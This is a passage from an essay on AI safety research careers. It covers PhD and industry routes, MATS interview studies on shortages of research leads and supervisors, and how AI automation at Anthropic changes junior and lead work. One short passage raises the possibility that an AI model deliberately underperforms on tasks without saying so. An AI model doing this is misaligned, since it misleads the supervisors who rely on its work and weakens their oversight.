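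Nanda advises PhD students to review their other options at least every six months, and to leave if a serious research organisation offers something better. He persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing excellent work in an interpretability PhD, to leave a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Being willing to leave makes starting a PhD less risky, because a student who leaves after two years hasn't committed all five. This works best for students who already have good papers, since they will get the offers.

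### Other routes to leading research

A contributor can also become a lead inside a company. Rogers-Smith describes research engineers gradually taking on more of a lead's work, though with less time for research than a PhD student has. Gleave is more pessimistic, because senior staff set the agenda at many companies and nonprofits, and the nonprofits often have fairly junior staff who may not be good mentors. He thinks a contributor job is a good start for a year or two, but that most people are unlikely to become leads that way.

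What a contributor can learn depends a lot on the team. In 2022 DeepMind's Alignment team ran many small projects at once, and its members could propose their own. Its Scalable Alignment team ran fewer projects, which focused on the largest models. A contributor would probably have had more chances to practise choosing projects on the Alignment team and more chances to learn large-scale engineering on the Scalable Alignment team. Someone who hopes to lead would benefit from asking, before accepting a job, who chose the team's last few projects and whether an engineer proposed any of them.

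Gleave also suggests that people who may want a PhD later check whether a job would let them publish and whether a manager there could write them a strong recommendation. Moving from an industry salary to a student's stipend is painful, so he recommends living on a fairly strict budget until then.

Residencies and fellowships are shorter. A residency is a temporary training post at a company, such as the six-month programme OpenAI offered in 2023. Rogers-Smith lists residencies as a way to become a lead without a PhD. In a mentored fellowship such as MATS, participants usually work full-time for several months, meet an experienced researcher every week and write a paper. Nanda says that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference after a few months in his group. They also leave with a reference from someone employers may already know. But a few months allows only one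 or two projects, and the mentor may have suggested the topic, so a fellowship prepares people better for a contributor job than for leading straight away.

The research lead at Timaeus recommends that people with no track record start with an open problem that looks like a weekend's work, publish the code and results, and use them to apply for something slightly bigger. The lead warns against spending three to six months only on study, because people find out what they need to learn by doing a project and then have something to show an employer. The lead did a PhD in combinatorics, worked for a couple of years as a software engineer at startups, and then did a fellowship.

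Nanda's route was quite different. He studied mathematics, did internships in quantitative finance and had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year out doing three AI safety internships at different labs, none of which he particularly enjoyed. Chris Olah then hired him at Anthropic as roughly the fourth member of its interpretability team. Nanda later joined DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he gradually took over, unsure whether he would be good at it. By mid-2025, at 26, he was leading about eight people.

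Nanda puts this down mostly to luck. He joined a tiny field just before it grew, and people in such a field can quickly become some of its most experienced researchers, even if they aren't exceptionally good. Interpretability now has hundreds of researchers, so a newcomer can't count on the same thing happening there. They might have a better chance in a newer area, although nobody can be sure which of those will grow.

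## Why research leads are scarce and what automation changes

People in AI safety often say that the field is short of research leads. MATS has looked into this twice. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other experts. In late 2025 MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

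Neither study was a quantitative survey. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously, and the team merged their views into a consensus without giving counts, so "most organisations" could mean a narrow majority or nearly all. In 2025 one person conducted and analysed all the interviews. MATS also has an interest in the answers, since it depends on donations and concluded that fellowships like its own play a crucial role in hiring. But some findings were awkward for MATS, such as the suspicion that the field was attracting too many applicants of a kind few employers wanted.

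### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues sorted people into three types:

- Connectors produce new ideas and agendas. They choose experiments using their own theories of how AI might become dangerous, and most can also run the experiments. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and let the results guide what they do next. The main example is Ethan Perez.
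- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at managing people, running projects and communicating.

These types don't correspond exactly to leads and contributors. Rogers-Smith's guide gave Christiano and Olah as examples of leads with novel agendas, but the MATS team classed Christiano as a Connector and Olah as an Iterator. It also classed Nanda, who runs a team, as an Iterator. An employer who asks for an Iterator may therefore want either a contributor or someone who will eventually lead.

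In 2024 the priorities were as follows:

| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research (according to its funders) | Iterators | Connectors |

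The large companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and had little use for a second person with different ideas. These organisations began to need managers when they reached around 20 staff. Universities also mainly wanted Iterators, though they rated Connectors more highly than companies or small organisations did.

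Many inexperienced would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. One interviewee complained that the field already had a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Most organisations would still have considered an experienced Connector with a record of influential ideas.

### Three different shortages

In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues set out to check the claim that a lack of research leadership was what mainly held the field back. They found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim held mainly for medium-sized organisations, and even these often needed people skills more than new insights.

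A shortage of research leads can mean too few people who come up with good research agendas, too few who can supervise junior researchers, or too few managers. The same person may do all three jobs, but an organisation can be short of people for one and have plenty for another.

The 2024 interviews seem to show little need for more originators, or "Connectors", but a commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A MATS author replied that the team had deliberately said little about founding new organisations. The objection seems right to me about hiring data, which are good evidence of where a Connector can find a job but not of whether the field needs new agendas.

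By late 2025 the complaint was mostly about a shortage of supervisors. MATS named the shortage of senior people who can guide others as a major bottleneck, and Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that mentorship was still the main one. Kidd also said that MATS hadn't taken on at least 100 would-be mentors who met its standard, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of places and money. But supervisors can still be scarce even if qualified mentors are available, because supervising an employee for years is a much bigger commitment than mentoring someone for three months.

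Research management is a separate problem from supervision. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management "a substantial bottleneck" and noted that great research managers often don't need to be great researchers. A supervisor can tell a junior researcher that an experiment won't settle the question, while a manager might notice that two people are building the same tool, or that someone has been stuck for a week and hasn't mentioned it.

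In the comments on the 2024 study, a MATS author estimated that each new safety team at an existing organisation would need one or two Amplifiers as managers and five to ten Iterators. If the field trained 100 Iterators but only five managers, and each manager could handle five to ten people, 50 to 75 of the Iterators would have no manager. The commenter also estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired those employees. These are one person's rough figures, and organisations that promote managers from within would need fewer new ones.

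### How a lack of supervisors sustains itself

According to MATS, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little guidance. They also fear hiring mistakes more, because a struggling recruit takes up time senior staff don't have.

This makes trusted references the main signal in hiring. Interviewees learned more about an applicant from having worked with them, or from a colleague whose standards they knew, than from job interviews, credentials or even publications. But only someone who has supervised an applicant can write that kind of reference, so a lack of supervisors limits the supply of references as well as training.

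Juniors who can't get in don't gain the experience they would need to supervise others later. Suppose, as an invented example, that each supervisor guides three juniors for five years and one of the three then becomes a supervisor. If no supervisors leave, their number doubles every five years, or grows by about 15% a year. If employers fill only half of those junior places, growth falls to about 8% a year. Caution that makes sense for each employer can therefore slow the whole field's growth.

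Hiring experienced people from other safety organisations doesn't solve the shortage. The organisation that hires a supervisor can take on more juniors, but the one that loses the supervisor has to take on fewer.

### Other explanations

Another view is that the field trains too many researchers and too few of everyone else. Most of its training programmes select people for research ability, so they do little for someone who would be a mediocre researcher but an excellent manager. 80,000 Hours adds that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research. It also sees shortages of founders, communicators, support staff and executives who have managed more than 30 people. Its article draws on a conversation with Kidd, so it isn't independent of MATS. However, 80,000 Hours reported hearing similar things from other leaders.

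Whether outsiders could fill these posts depends on how technical the work is. yams and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Kidd told Haimes that people can learn operations skills in a well-run organisation, but technical skills are harder to learn on the job. A manager who mainly keeps projects on schedule could probably come from another industry, but one who has to decide which of two projects to cancel needs to understand both.

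The claim about support staff also needs some qualification. Kidd said MATS had recently hired only 2 to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, and he counts operations as a different role from the Amplifiers he finds scarce. An operations specialist may be very good at arranging contracts and office space but unable to follow a machine learning paper.

In the 2025 interviews, MATS heard of some large, established organisations that clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't get permission to add staff. More training or better references wouldn't help there, because the obstacle was how the organisations allocated posts internally.

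### Proposed remedies

Interviewees in 2025 suggested several ways to make hiring less risky, including a standard evaluation that a mentor fills in at the end of a fellowship, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Like Nanda, they found ordinary academic references of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A standard form would help only if mentors used the scale honestly. If they gave every fellow nine out of ten, the form would be no more useful to employers than those references.

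Organisations disagreed about how long to observe candidates. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Only three four-week trials fit into three months, so screening that many people would also require taking more of them at once, which would need more supervisors.

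MATS also relayed proposals to let fellows practise in large shared codebases, give them a broader view of AI strategy, and place people interested in governance in real policy work. It presented no results for any of them.

Some organisations have tried dividing the lead's job. A MATS author wrote in 2024 that DeepMind had separated people managers from research leads, and that several growing organisations had made similar changes. A people manager can then handle careers and day-to-day problems without also setting a research agenda. This could free a good deal of the lead's time, but the lead still has to give the scientific guidance.

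MATS tries to increase the number of supervisors. Kidd told Haimes that it picks the people it can turn into research leads and field-builders fastest, even if other applicants would improve more. Many of its fellows have since gained practice at leading by mentoring at AI Safety Camp or SPAR, two programmes that require less commitment. Relatively few have become Amplifiers, although the 2024 study found strong demand for them. Neither fact shows how much MATS changed what its fellows went on to do.

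### What AI does to the contributor's job

The organisations interviewed in 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. A MATS author added in the comments that companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones with "extreme research taste".

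MATS reported that experienced engineers got much more out of coding agents than juniors did. The experienced engineers noticed when the code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted the output and built on it until somebody had to rewrite the whole thing. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a larger study by Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, points in a similar direction. People made most decisions about what to do, and the agent made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction.

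Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September.

"Led" has a narrower meaning here than in "research lead". IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that on the scale Anthropic used, an AI leads a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. That is closer to what a very independent contributor does. Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the tasks measured, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

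Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. It is not ideal for an AI company to use its own model to grade that model's contribution. The figure also covers AI research in general rather than safety research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides some outside evidence, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed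 the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Faster execution doesn't necessarily free up supervisors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses data up to May 2026, warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A lead who replaces three junior researchers with thirty agents has more results to check, and the agents' mistakes can be harder to spot.

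Besides making honest mistakes, an AI model could deliberately do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. A supervisor would need to know what good work on the task looks like to notice that the model could have done better.

### Whether AI will do the lead's job too

In mid-2026 Anthropic still thought people had the advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But AI was already doing some of this work.

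In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored progress on a scale where 0% matched the weak supervisor alone and 100% matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

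The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which goes well beyond carrying out someone else's plan. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results, the parts of a lead's job that come before the first experiment.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the earlier work, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the two choices. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The improvement over five months is more informative than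 the 64% itself, which doesn't show that Claude had better judgement overall because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

This fits the two tests of AI taste described earlier, in which models did much better at choosing experiments than at proposing new research. AI may take over the lead's decisions within a project before it takes over the choice of project. Until it can do both, each lead will direct much more work, so their choice of problem will matter more.

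Anthropic thinks AI systems may acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. If that happens soon, the shortage of leads may end by itself. If it doesn't, the field will need leads even more than it does today, and employers will have spent the intervening years hiring fewer juniors.

### How juniors would learn

At Anthropic, new staff have usually started with tasks that someone else specified, such as fixing a broken button. They then moved on to open-ended problems, such as finding out why a network slows down, and eventually to deciding what the team should build. Claude can now do most of the specified tasks and a growing share of the open-ended ones. A junior employee who skips both may end up deciding what the team should build without having learned how experiments go wrong.

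People also learn from small requests for help. One Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for help getting a script running, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Claude answers faster, but the senior colleague no longer sees what the junior is struggling with, and the junior misses anything else the conversation might have covered.

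On the other hand, agents could give juniors much more practice at choosing projects. If agents cut a project from three months to three weeks, a junior can see the outcome of about 17 choices a year instead of four. That would speed up the slowest kind of feedback in research, if the junior can tell whether the agent's result is real.

It might be sensible to train juniors by having them predict each result before the agent runs the experiment, redo a few experiments by hand, and look for errors that a supervisor has planted in the agent's work. The planted errors would give them quick feedback on how well they check work, a skill employers expect to need more of. None of the interviewees reported trying this, and it would still take some of a supervisor's time.
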